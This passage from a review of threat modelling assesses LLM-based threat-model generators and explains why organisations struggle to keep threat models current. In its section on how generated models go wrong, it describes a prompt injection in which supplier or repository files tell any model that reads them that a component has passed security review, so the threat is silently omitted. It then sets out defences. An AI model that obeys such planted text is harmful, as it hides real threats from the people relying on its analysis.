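ASTRIDE has the weakest evidence. In the examples, one model found only prompt injection before it was trained on the synthetic diagrams. After training, it also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools, but this may only show that it learned the vocabulary of the training data. Bandara and colleagues also report signs of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples better than new ones. They call the platform accurate but don't report how many of the threats in the test diagrams it found.

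AegisShield's test was much larger, but it was easy to pass. Each run produced 18 threats, and Grofsky counted the run as a success if at least one of them had a similarity of 0.7 or more to an expert's threat. A run could pass while missing nearly all the threats the experts had found. In 14 of the 15 case studies, significantly more than half of the runs passed. Of all the comparisons between generated and expert threats of the same STRIDE type, 7% reached 0.7.

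AegisShield matched 85.4% of its 8,100 threats to ATT&CK entries, but this doesn't show that the matches were correct. None of Grofsky's three hypotheses was about whether the outside data improved the threats, although that data is the tool's main addition.

Auspex's test comes closest to ordinary use, because the judges knew the systems well. They considered 58% of the threats realistic. Many of the rejected threats were for one system, and Crossman and colleagues think this is because it was a platform shared by many applications, not a single application. The test didn't measure how many threats Auspex missed. The researchers had hand-made threat models of all eight systems but couldn't use them as reference answers, because the experts who wrote them had followed no common standard.

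The experts could also correct the STRIDE types that Auspex had assigned, but they changed none on seven of the eight systems. The types may all have been correct, or the experts may not have checked every one. At least 50 of the false positives must have been on those seven systems, and an expert who has just called a threat impossible has little reason to check its type.

### Measuring the quality of a generated threat model

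The results depend heavily on the measure. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) compiled 100 realistic systems on Amazon's cloud, with reference threat models written by pairs of security engineers. The best language models scored above 98% on coverage of STRIDE but below 50% on coverage of ATT&CK. Part of this gap is probably because STRIDE has only six categories, so a list that includes them all will score well even if it describes few attacks precisely. The work took more than 2,500 hours of expert time, about 25 per system, so few companies could build a similar test for their own services.

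*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those by novices and experts for two applications that use biometric login. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts had found. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model.

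Some researchers grade the whole report instead. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two people scored security reports from one to five on criteria such as architecture overview and threat identification. GPT-5 mini scored highest. Such grading can show that a report has all its parts, but a reader also needs to know whether the threats it lists are useful.

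In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw and proposes a countermeasure, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system. A traditional tool might produce only "User can be spoofed", whereas a language model can describe an attacker who gets past facial recognition with a photograph of the user. But models also repeat common security advice. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT warned of attackers who repeatedly try different facial measurements and recommended limiting the number of attempts, as it might for any login page.

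Using a second model as a judge is cheaper than using people. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that builds attack trees with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has a panel of model-based raters score them. A judge from a different model family came within one level of the panel on 97.6% of the graded judgements. This shows that the scores don't depend much on one family, but models trained on similar text may miss the same threats.

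GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest large models in these tests, are no longer the strongest available. Current models may well do better, particularly at recognising realistic threats, but they will still depend on the documents they receive.

### How generated threat models go wrong

If a language model is given an outdated diagram, it will write a threat model that is outdated despite its new date. For example, if the assistant team uploads a drawing from before the platform team added E, the language model will describe a system that can't send email. Earlier threat models are also risky sources because they may contain outdated claims, such as that only staff read tickets. Jedrzejewski and colleagues add that language models tend to prefer text written by other language models. An error in one generated threat model could therefore spread to the next if a company keeps them among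 its source documents.

ThreatForest reduces this problem by taking its evidence from the code repository and rejecting any threat that refers to a nonexistent component. This check would catch a threat to a retired service, but it wouldn't show that threats to a new service are missing. Giving the model a current system graph built from code, configuration and traffic would help with both.

Invented details are easy to catch when there is a list to check them against. AegisShield produced 93 ATT&CK identifiers that didn't match the catalogue, about 1% of its output, and a program can reject these. An invented data flow is harder to spot if the graph is incomplete, because a flow missing from the graph may still be real.

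Output also varies between runs. In AegisShield's worst case study, only 19 of 30 runs on the same input contained a threat close to one of the experts'. ThreMoLIA's two results with documentation differed too. If the combined figure counts each vulnerability found in either result once, the two shared 48 vulnerabilities, six appeared only with less documentation, and four only with more. Combining several runs finds more threats but gives reviewers more to read.

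Variation is a particular problem for updates. If a threat disappears from this month's version, the reviewer can't tell whether the team fixed the problem or the model left it out by chance. One way to reduce variation is greedy decoding, a setting in which the model chooses the most likely next word at every step. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), a study of threats to 5G networks, ran this setting only once per threat because it gives the same answer every time. This makes repeated runs comparable, but changing one sentence of the input may still change much of the output. Shostack warns in his blog post *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* that tiny changes in a prompt can have large effects.

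Regenerating a threat model can also erase the record of people's decisions. Suppose the assistant team has agreed to keep E on condition that an employee approves every message. A new draft might list the leak through E as an open threat, and the team would then repeat an old discussion. Or the draft might omit the leak because the approval step exists. The threat model would then no longer explain why that step matters, and someone may remove it to save time.

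OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a product that reads a code repository and drafts a threat model that the team can edit. Later scans use the edited version as context, according to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*. OpenAI says the product then reviews merged code changes. But the threat model is a short summary of details such as entry points, trust boundaries and sensitive data, so a company would probably need to record its decisions about individual threats elsewhere.

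It would be safer to store each decision in the graph under a permanent identifier and let the model only propose changes. The model could suggest adding, rewording or removing a threat, and the owner would accept or reject each suggestion. A threat missing from the model's output would stay in the record until a person removed it.

The last problem is that some of the documents may contain text written by an attacker. A repository can include files from outside projects, and suppliers write their own descriptions of their tools. An attacker could use one of these files to tell any model that reads it that the component has passed a security review and needs no further analysis. This is prompt injection, like the hidden passage in Pecka and colleagues' paper. The attack succeeds if the draft omits a threat, even if the model doesn't call a tool or leak anything, and a reviewer will rarely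 notice the omission.

Outside threat data is another entry point. AegisShield, for example, puts text from a public exchange of attack reports into its prompts. A threat model generator therefore belongs in the system graph as a component with its own threats. The company should limit what the generator can read and give it no way to send data outside or mark a threat as resolved. It is also useful to check the generator's output against attack paths that a program computes from the graph by fixed rules, because instructions in a document can't make that program skip a path.

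### A consistency test with two versions of a system

None of the tests gave the four tools an old and a new version of the same system, although keeping a threat model current depends on handling the differences between versions. A company could run such a test without a complete list of correct threats by using metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a known change to the input should affect the output. It would take one description of the support assistant, make a single change, and compare the threats a tool lists before and after.

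| Change to the description | Expected effect on the threats |
|---|---|
| None | The same threats |
| "Ticket system" becomes "helpdesk" throughout | The same threats under the new name |
| The platform team adds E, which can email outsiders | New threats of leaked customer records and of strangers using the company to send email, with the old threats still present |
| Customers can read tickets | The accepted threat of customer details in tickets needs a new decision |
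| The platform team removes E again | The threats from before E |

Two numbers would summarise each comparison: the share of still-applicable old threats that the tool lists again, and the share of expected new threats that it finds. Both are necessary because a tool that always printed the old list would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

The company should run the tool several times on each version of the system description to see how much the output varies when the description stays the same. Suppose the tool lists 20 threats for the first version, all of which should still apply after E is added, but only 15 reappear. If two runs on the unchanged description also share only 15 of 20 threats, the loss is probably ordinary variation. If they share 19, adding E has displaced other threats. AegisShield would be prone to displacing threats because it always returns three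 for each STRIDE type, however many components the system has.

The comparison should match threats by attacker, component and result instead of by wording. "A can change records in C" and "A can't change records in C" are nearly identical, so a similarity score might treat them as the same threat. A person should also check a sample of the matches.

A tool can be consistent and still wrong, so this test can't replace a test that uses known vulnerabilities. But this test uses the company's own systems, and the assistant team could write the five expected effects in an afternoon. The company could also repeat it whenever the supplier replaces the model.

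### Automation and human sessions

The main arguments for automation are speed and coverage. Crossman and colleagues say that Auspex takes minutes for work that takes people weeks or months, and AegisShield produces a full report in under ten minutes. Grofsky cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. For an application that nobody has examined, even a mediocre draft may reveal something. Shostack doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon, but he accepts that using one may be better than doing no threat modelling or leaving it to untrained people. (He advises IriusRisk, which sells AI features for threat modelling.)

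These times don't include review. Auspex produced about 31 threats per system, so a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than two and a half hours. That is still a large saving if the reviewer reads carefully, but Shostack expects many reviewers won't, because the output is tedious to read and sounds confident even when it is wrong.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research that found manual STRIDE analysis is relatively slow and that people miss threats too. They also cite a study in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete. A good generated description could therefore help human reviewers even if they rejected many of the threats listed with it.

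A meeting can bring out facts that no document contains. When the assistant team says that only staff read tickets, someone from the support team can reply that customers will get accounts next month. Both teams then know that the assistant's threat model depends on who can read tickets, and the support team is more likely to ask before it changes the login. A generated report can state this dependency only if someone has already written it down, and the support team may never read the report.

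People also have to judge what a threat would mean for the business. A model can suggest hiding the fields that A writes until an employee has checked them, but it can't determine from a diagram how many customers would leave because of slower answers, or whether the company would rather pay some false refunds than delay real ones. Someone responsible for the result has to make that choice.

The two approaches can work together if the model prepares a draft and the meeting concentrates on new threats, disputed assumptions and decisions. Relying on drafts for everything carries a risk, though. The experts who rejected 85 of Auspex's threats knew what was possible because they had already modelled those systems by hand. Reviewers who have only read generated threat models may not be able to tell which threats are possible. A company could therefore hold full sessions for the services that handle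 customer records and payments, and have participants list their own threats before they see the model's draft.

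## What keeps organisations from maintaining their threat models

Security specialists generally agree that threat models need regular updates, but interviews suggest that many organisations write one and rarely return to it. They attribute this more to problems with time, ownership and missing information than to a lack of methods.

### What interviews and surveys found

*Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani, 2021) reports interviews with 11 security experts from nine organisations. In cyber-physical systems, such as cars and power grids, software controls physical equipment. Eight of the experts had some process for updating threat models, but they shared no common approach. One analysed only new components and the existing ones they affected. Another looked for changes in the source code's version history and periodically discussed their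 effects with the architect. A third used a questionnaire to decide whether changes altered the ranking of earlier threats. Some participants updated threat models only as a formality, so that a system could move to the next stage of development.

The paper's introduction says that organisations often don't update the threat models of modified systems, while its conclusion says that most participants practise continuous threat modelling. Both could be true, because an organisation can have a process and rarely use it. The researchers had hoped to watch experts model an open-source system, but the volunteers declined, partly because it would take too long.

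For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists from seven organisations, each with thousands of employees, between August 2022 and February 2023. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling should be continuous, but in practice it was mostly a one-time activity. Reassessment depended on the development team's willingness and the product owner's priorities. No organisation used its build pipeline, the automated steps that test and release software, to trigger a review. Security teams were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications already in use that had never had a threat model.

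Practice may well be worse in organisations outside the sample. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), the fuller report on the same interviews, notes that most participants were advocates of threat modelling. The sample included no organisation that had tried it and given up.

Later studies report similar findings. According to Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), over three quarters of security practitioners at medium and large software organisations consider threat modelling a top priority, but under half do it formally for every release. Security Compass sells threat modelling software, so it has a commercial interest in the first figure being high. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 of 26 interviewees agreed that threat modelling is widely used and eight disagreed.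 Wide use does not show that threat models are kept current, because a company can model every new product without ever updating the models of its old ones.

There is even less evidence about teams that build AI products. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers, but they were judging methods they had not yet used, so they could not report how much work maintenance takes. The interview studies didn't measure the hours spent on updates either.

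### Six messaging apps and their desktop versions

Drift can also show in a finished product. *Threat Models over Space and Time* (Das Chowdhury, Sameen and colleagues, 2023) examines six messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The apps began on phones, and their designers worried mainly about network eavesdroppers. All six later gained desktop versions. An abusive partner, an employer's administrator or a border official can often get access to a laptop for a few minutes, so a threat model revised for the desktop should include such people.

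The researchers installed an app on two MacBooks and set up a victim's account on one and a different account on the other. They then copied the app's stored data from the first laptop to the second and checked whether they could use the second to pose as the victim.

| App | What the copied data allowed |
|---|---|
| Signal | Reading old messages, and sending and receiving new ones as the victim |
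| WhatsApp | Sending and receiving messages as the victim, though linked devices eventually expire |
| Telegram | Posing as the victim, including in new secret chats |
| Element | Seeing whom the victim had contacted and when, but not sending or receiving messages |
| Viber | Nothing, because the copy closed as soon as it started |
| Wickr Me | Nothing, because the copy didn't work |

Signal kept the key to its message database in an unencrypted file. When the researchers unlinked the victim's laptop from the phone, the copy stopped working, but they reconnected it with login details captured from the phone app. Viber resisted copying because the owner's phone had to authorise each desktop installation.

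Das Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the designers had revised their threat models to varying degrees, but the researchers inferred those models from public documentation and the apps' behaviour. If an app can be copied, its designers may have overlooked the risk on laptops, or they may have considered it and accepted it. Signal's designers probably knew about the problem, since people had been discussing the unencrypted key on its public forum and issue tracker since 2017. The test therefore shows that some apps' protection didn't keep up with a new setting, but not whether the designers had updated their threat models. A recorded assumption such as "nobody else can read the files on the user's computer" would have settled the question.

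### Flows between teams

A flow such as A to T crosses from one team's system into another's, so each team can reasonably expect the other to review it. One of the Dutch participants considered such expectations a bigger problem than inconsistent diagrams. Another said that no single accurate record of the architecture existed, even in outline. Most participants also found threat modelling results hard to interpret, and one worried that two teams would read the same threat model differently.

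As one remedy, researchers have tried training people to look for threats between components. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compared the work of software engineering students at Purdue University over three terms. In the first two, students learned only STRIDE and mostly found threats to single components. Students in the third term also had a lecture on systems thinking, which covers relationships between parts and the perspectives of different people, and they found threats to the whole system too.

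The lecture may not explain all of the improvement, because the third group also had a new modelling tool and an assignment that required more detailed reasoning. Students also don't have to persuade another department to fix anything. A company would still have to name an owner for each flow. The receiving team is a sensible default because it decides what its service accepts. The support team would therefore own the flow from A to T.

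### Effort that grows with connections

One Dutch participant said the time STRIDE takes rises exponentially with the number of flows in and out of an application. The checklist grows more slowly, since STRIDE-per-element applies three threat types to each flow. But six components can have up to 30 one-way connections, 12 can have up to 132, and the number of paths through them can grow exponentially. The 12 industrial experts in *AsIf* (2024) rated modelling the system and detecting threats as involved and complex, and saw automation and traceable documentation as the biggest areas for improvement.

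The usual remedy is to review less at a time. The expert mentioned above reassessed only new and affected components, and Trail of Bits tells clients that it doesn't expect them to maintain every table and diagram in its reports. The Dutch organisations preferred several sessions of about two hours to one half-day session, because people lost interest in long meetings.

These remedies make the work more bearable, but the evidence for them is practitioners' experience. A fair test would have one group do a partial review and another a complete review of the same change, then compare the threats each missed. Partial reviews also depend on someone correctly identifying the affected components, which is difficult when the documentation is out of date. One Dutch participant said it almost always was, and that each session began with correcting the diagram.

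### Suppliers who disclose little

A car industry expert told Jamil and colleagues that manufacturers can't do continuous threat modelling properly because they don't know all the threats to their suppliers' parts. Companies that rely on cloud services have a similar problem. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, participants who depended heavily on outside providers checked only whether the providers' security features were sufficient, and left responsibility for other threats to the providers. This saves work, but the customer may not find out when the provider's assessment goes out of date.

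Some of the Dutch organisations did threat modelling during procurement, when they could still set security requirements or choose another supplier. Participants said that in one case this later prevented a ransomware attack. This is the most concrete success in the interviews, but it is a single account from people who favour the practice.

Suppliers could also publish their threat models, as Kohnfelder and Shostack propose. These writers list losing a sale over a customer's security concerns as one occasion to update a threat model. Buyers who ask for a current threat model, and sometimes go elsewhere when they don't get one, would give suppliers a commercial reason to maintain it. A published version may leave out anything the supplier's lawyers find embarrassing, so customers should still ask about the particular assumptions they rely on.

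### Scarce security staff

Several Dutch organisations had too few security specialists to support all their development teams. Developers could do most of the work but often lacked the confidence to start without an expert. Training materials helped only a little, and one participant doubted that teams read them. One organisation hired an outside expert, and an employee shadowed the expert for three months. The participants considered this a success, but the aim was to introduce threat modelling, and the interviews don't show whether the resulting models stayed current.

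More staff may not be enough either. Most companies in IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report* produced between 10 and 100 threat models a year. A forum post about the survey, *How many threat models does your team create in a year?*, adds that this was true regardless of the size of the security team or the number of security champions (developers who promote security within their own teams). But the range is so wide that a company could go from 15 models to 90 and still be within it. The figure also counts models created, so a team that spent the year updating old ones might appear unproductive.

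Automated drafts still need a specialist's review. The Dutch participants mostly avoided threat modelling tools, except for drawing, because the tools needed a lot of detail and their output took expertise to interpret.

### Findings that never reach the issue tracker

Developers usually plan their work in an issue tracker, so they tend to put other tasks ahead of a finding that appears only in a report. Most of the Dutch organisations had no strict process for following up findings. Participants blamed a lack of time more than a lack of interest, and said that some product owners ignored security recommendations. Managers may not notice unresolved findings, since 52% of respondents to IriusRisk's survey had no regular reporting to management and only 25% had a dashboard for threat models.

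Siddhi and Coles strongly recommend automatically creating a ticket for each threat and countermeasure, and the developers in the small company survey asked for a similar connection. A Dutch participant who had considered the idea feared having ten thousand open tickets. It would be more manageable to create tickets only for countermeasures the team has agreed to, and to keep each threat open until someone has tested the fix.

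The Dutch organisations more often relied on penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. These tests tended to find problems that the threat model had already identified but the team had not fixed. The tests are a useful backup, but the company pays to find the same problem twice, and attackers can exploit it in the meantime.

### Reference lists that keep changing

A threat model can also need updating because someone has revised a list it refers to. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is revised by its publisher every quarter. arc42's *AIUC-1* compares the standard to SOC 2, a common security standard for service companies, and notes that AIUC-1 is the commercial initiative of a single small company. OWASP has mapped AIUC-1's requirements to its own Top 10 for agentic applications, so a team can look up the requirements related to a risk such as memory poisoning, or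 the risks that a requirement addresses.

The mapping saves teams from making the comparison themselves and identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and runtime containment (limiting what an agent can do while it runs). A company that used AIUC-1 as its only checklist might miss threats in those areas. The mapping can go out of date when either list changes. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues released the agentic Top 10 in December 2025, OWASP had to update its longer catalogue of agent threats to match.

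Suppose a company has 50 agents and each agent's threat model links 20 threats to AIUC-1 requirements. Checking all 1,000 links takes about 83 hours at five minutes each, or more than 330 hours a year if the company does it every quarter. If it checks only links to changed requirements, and a tenth of them change, the work takes about eight hours a quarter. If it also keeps one shared catalogue of, say, 60 threats in its own words and links only that catalogue to outside lists, checking the six changed links would take half an hour.

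Each link should include the edition of both lists, so that a reviewer can tell a renumbered requirement from a new one. The team should reopen an assessment only for a new requirement, because it may describe an attack that nobody has considered, whereas renumbering doesn't change the risk.

### What the law requires

Most of the Dutch participants preferred to persuade developers to do threat modelling rather than compel them. They feared that compulsory threat modelling would become a box-ticking exercise, and one expected people to stop writing problems down. However, many manufacturers will soon be legally required to keep a risk assessment current.

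The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning to maintenance. They must document the assessment and update it "as appropriate" during the support period, which is at least five years unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use, operating environment and the assets to protect. Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, and update the assessment where necessary when they learn of new vulnerabilities.

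The regulation entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The risk assessment duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from those duties unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them. A manufacturer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

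The Act doesn't prescribe a method such as STRIDE or a fixed interval between reviews. A threat model with dated decisions and recorded assumptions would be good evidence that a manufacturer had updated its assessment when appropriate. The company with the support assistant probably has no such duty, because it runs the assistant for itself. It would have one if it sold the assistant as a software product. Services that people use only over the web are generally outside the Act, unless a product needs them to perform one of its functions.

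Other rules apply to particular products. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a risk management process, and to review and update it regularly throughout the system's life. UN Regulation No. 155 requires car makers to have a process for keeping their risk assessments current. But some participants in Jamil and colleagues' study also had a process, and updated their threat models only to pass a development stage, so an inspector should ask what the last few updates changed.

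### Measuring freshness

A company could start by measuring the share of observed flows that appear in its threat model. After the platform team adds the email tool and customers get access to tickets, the support assistant has eight flows. If the threat model still shows the original five, its score is 63%. The three missing flows are the ones that let data leave the company, so the threat model is worse than the score suggests. A program could raise the score to 100% by importing the missing flows without anyone assessing them, so the company should count a flow only after its owner has reviewed it.

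Other measures have similar weaknesses.

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of observed flows that an owner has reviewed | A short recording misses rare flows, and traffic doesn't show unused permissions |
| Time since the last review | Someone can renew the date without reading the model, and a stable service may not need a new review |
| Time from a change to a recorded decision | It leaves out changes that nobody noticed, and rewards people for closing alerts quickly |
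| Share of recorded assumptions checked in the past 90 days | Teams may record only the assumptions that are easy to check |
| Share of agreed countermeasures that someone has tested | Teams can improve the score by agreeing to fewer countermeasures |

Using several of these together makes them harder to manipulate. A company can also choose statements from its threat models at random each quarter and ask the owners to show that each one is still true. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if a tenth of the statements are false, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no false ones, while a sample of 30 has a 4% chance.
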